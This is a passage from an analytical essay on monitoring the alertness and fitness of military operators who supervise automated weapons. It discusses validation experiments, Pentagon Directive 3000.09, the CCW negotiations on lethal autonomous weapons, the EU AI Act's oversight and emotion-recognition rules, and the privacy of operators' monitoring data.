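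Estimates that a pilot is having a sudden medical emergency are much harder to validate. Woodruff and colleagues report that hardly any labelled recordings of impairment in real flight exist. They also cite a US estimate of 0.058 medical incapacitations per 100,000 airline flight hours, or about one in 1.7 million hours. Observing 100 cases at that rate would take more than 170 million flight hours. Fighter pilots face different risks, but a gate that required proof from real emergencies might never open. A designer would have to accept evidence from simulators and hospitals, or rely on a simpler safeguard.

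Relaxing the gates can also be dangerous. Woodruff and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that a heart rate below 30 or above 200 beats a minute may indicate incapacitation. But a loose sensor could produce the same reading, and they warn that an unnecessary emergency response can be hazardous. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence, such as an abnormal heart rate, a slumped posture and closed eyes.

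### An experiment that could count against it

Vogl hypothesizes that combining explicit gates with a record of uncertainty that stays with the evidence will improve on less constrained systems in calibration, in the choice of when to act, or in how well the operator and machine perform together. He accepts that the added complexity is not justified if simpler systems do as well.

The first part of a test could use recorded flights. Researchers would build two monitors with the same data, prediction models and available aids, but only one would have gates. They would then remove a sensor's data, add noise, misalign the recordings slightly in time, substitute an unsuitable baseline or change the task. A good gated monitor would draw more limited conclusions after these changes, while the other might keep reporting conclusions with unjustifiably high certainty.

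A monitor can make fewer errors by making fewer forecasts, so counting wrong forecasts would not be enough. Suppose the ungated monitor makes 1,000 forecasts and gets 100 wrong. The gated one withholds 400 and gets 30 of the other 600 wrong, which halves the error rate from 10% to 5%. If the 400 withheld forecasts included 20 correct hazard warnings, the operators would not have received them. Vogl therefore wants researchers to report unnecessary withholding and delays as well as errors. He would also compare forecasts that use mental states with construct-light forecasts of the same events.

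Recordings cannot show what an intervention would have changed, so the second part needs people in a simulator. Vogl proposes comparing limited, adaptive help with fixed automation, deliberate restraint and other policies. Researchers would measure flying performance, workload, situation awareness, reliance on the machine, and how well operators override it or recover.

To isolate the effect of an aid, researchers could randomly give or withhold it each time the forecast exceeded the limit. Pilots who received no aid would show how often people recover by themselves. Researchers would also need to give the aid sometimes when the forecast was low, because where the limit should be depends on how much the aid harms pilots who are coping.

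## Rules on human judgement and on monitoring the operator

Vogl wants designers to show that an estimate of the operator is reliable before a machine acts on it. Existing rules on military AI rarely require such an estimate. US policy and the draft international text require human judgement over weapons, but neither requires anyone to check during an engagement whether the person exercising that judgement is alert, rested or overloaded. European Union law addresses the operator's state of mind more fully, but it excludes military systems.

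### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on autonomous weapons and replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This applies both to autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated, and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

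The standard does not require a person to approve every shot. Before the 2023 revision, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the policy never used the phrase "human in the loop". The word "appropriate" is also deliberately vague. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement to the UN that the right level of judgement changes with the weapon's environment. The article also lists the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail as relevant factors. It does not list the operator's condition, although an exhausted crew with one minute to decide can exercise less judgement than a rested one.

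The US Department of Defense is more specific about training and equipment. The armed services must train operators and commanders to understand what these weapons' autonomous functions can and cannot do in realistic conditions, review that training periodically, and certify that operators have been trained. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, clearly show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

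These rules address causes of the Patriot shootdowns, including poor training and an order to ready the launchers that also caused a missile launch. But certification happens long before an engagement and can't show an operator's condition at 2.48 a.m. Fitness checks, such as the Air Force's minimum rest period before a flight and medical clearance by flight surgeons, also come before the mission. Once it begins, responsibility falls on the people involved. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023) describes the duty of commanders and operators to use these weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement, a duty that is the same for an overloaded operator.

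The directive also requires a weapon to complete an engagement within time, geographic and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for further instructions. A case described in Just Security would test this rule, though the article uses it to question how the Pentagon defines a group of targets. In that case, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. A program can easily enforce limits on time and area, but those limits don't show whether the commander would want the drones to hunt for individual tanks.

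Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit this exemption when it defends a base. The training and interface rules would still apply, but Patriot would not need senior approval, even though its operators have very little time to exercise judgement.

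In 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The update was still pending on 24 July, so the deadline passed by late October at the latest. No revised version appears to have come out by the end of November, so the 2023 text seems to be the latest available.

The United States approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to Bloomberg's account, carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revision envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true because the revision's new chapter is about the future and the official was describing current practice. But the change would have more operators watch automation for long periods, which Hawley found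 people do very poorly.

Written guidelines don't guarantee that anyone monitors the machine, let alone its operator. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed one official on each of ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The sample of ten, from more than 300 projects, is too small to establish how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

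### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains that in 2023 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

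The December 2025 draft of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) included "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout a weapon's life. It also called for realistic testing, and for guidance and training so that operators and those in the chain of command would understand the weapon's capabilities and limits. By August 2026 the draft listed specific measures for human judgement and control, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) welcomed as practical guidance. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep two safeguards: an assurance that only a human could change the weapon's targets and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

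The experts then changed the wording to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" attached to both nouns, since "control" alone could arguably include control by software. According to a UN transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In another transcript, a speaker explained that the draft's wording on the chain of command was meant to include the personnel who control the weapon, since they may not be the same people as those in the wider chain.

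The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a preparatory meeting, according to a UN transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. It also says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those qualities matter because operators can't easily tell when to overrule a weapon whose behaviour they can't predict.

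States can also read the remaining words narrowly. Türkiye said in a statement transcribed by the UN that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Another delegation told the UN meeting it supported draft provisions against automation bias. The known measures would give operators training and a means of intervening, but they include no check on operators' fatigue or attention.

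The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (Yeni Şafak) reports that the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations rejected the word "negotiate".

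A group of government experts has two years to develop it. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the group can also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Support for negotiations is broad, though the published totals measure different things. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations in September, 70 of them parties to the CCW. The ICRC cites 163 states that, in a UN General Assembly committee in October, backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But the CCW works by consensus among its 128 parties, so even a large majority can't adopt a binding rule over Russian or American objections. Some observers and former officers therefore want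 states to consider a process outside the CCW.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in policing, recruitment and critical infrastructure. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

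These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the requirements for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, awareness of automation bias may not be enough, because an overseer who has read a warning about it may still approve a wrong recommendation when busy. A stronger test would be to put known errors into a realistic exercise and count how many the overseer catches.

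Article 5, a separate provision already in force, limits monitoring of the overseer by banning AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble says that emotions do not include physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines follow this distinction. They interpret the exception narrowly, with "safety" meaning the protection of life and health, so general monitoring of stress at work does not qualify.

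The law distinguishes fatigue from emotion, but a sensor cannot easily do so because either can produce the same reading. A monitor that labelled a reading "tired" would fall outside the ban, but it would need the safety exception if it labelled the same reading "anxious". Vogl's construct-light forecasts might avoid this problem, because a prediction that a pilot will respond late names no emotion. The employer could still misuse the underlying data.

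Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act. If a company sold the same monitor to an airline and an air force, the Act would cover the airline's use but not the air force's exclusively military use. The preamble justifies the exclusion partly on the grounds that public international law is a better framework for military AI. However, the text from Geneva offers little to an operator who objects to being monitored.

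### Who may use the readings

Monitoring military operators is most justified when they cannot recognise their own impairment. In the hypoxia experiment, pilots' blood oxygen fell minutes before they reported symptoms. Operators may also hide a problem they do recognise, especially from a senior colleague. An unfit missile operator endangers many other people, which is a good reason to give their privacy less weight than an office worker's.

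Monitoring records can also protect operators. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director. If investigators of a similar accident found records of a crew showing signs of exhaustion for hours, some of the blame might move to whoever had scheduled the shift.

A commander who receives data from monitoring an operator may also decide on that operator's assignments, promotion and discipline. American health-privacy rules (HIPAA) already allow military health providers to give commanders information needed for the mission, including to judge fitness for duty. The Pentagon limits this for mental health care in Instruction 6490.08. Providers normally do not tell a commander that someone has sought such care, but they must in certain cases, such as when there is a serious risk of harm to the person, to others or to a mission. Even then, they should disclose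 as little as necessary. The instruction's stated purpose is to reduce the stigma of seeking care, so the Pentagon accepts that what commanders learn can affect whether people ask for help.

HIPAA applies mainly to health providers and insurers, so a heart-rate recording made by a weapon console might have less protection than one made in a clinic.

Consent also offers little protection. European data-protection authorities consider employees' consent doubtful in most cases because employers have power over them, and a subordinate under military orders is in an even weaker position. The pilots in the experiments could decline to take part, but a serving pilot who refused to wear a sensor might lose the right to fly.

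Inaccurate readings would make career decisions unfair as well as intrusive. The invented monitor described earlier detects 85% of overloaded minutes and wrongly flags 15% of the others. It would flag an operator who is overloaded 5% of the time in 18.5% of minutes, and one who is never overloaded in 15%. A third operator might also never be overloaded but have an unusual heart rhythm that raises the false-alarm rate to 25%. A commander who ranked the three by their number of alarms would rank the third operator worst, below the one who is sometimes overloaded.

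One compromise is to show the readings only to the crew and delete them after the mission. This would protect careers but destroy evidence that accident investigators might need and data that engineers need to check whether the monitor works. Another is to keep the recordings for safety investigations and bar commanders from using them in appraisals or discipline. But somebody still has to receive the live warning if an unfit operator is to be relieved. If that person is the operator's commander, a rule can keep the warning out of the personnel file, but the commander will still remember it when considering the operator for promotion.
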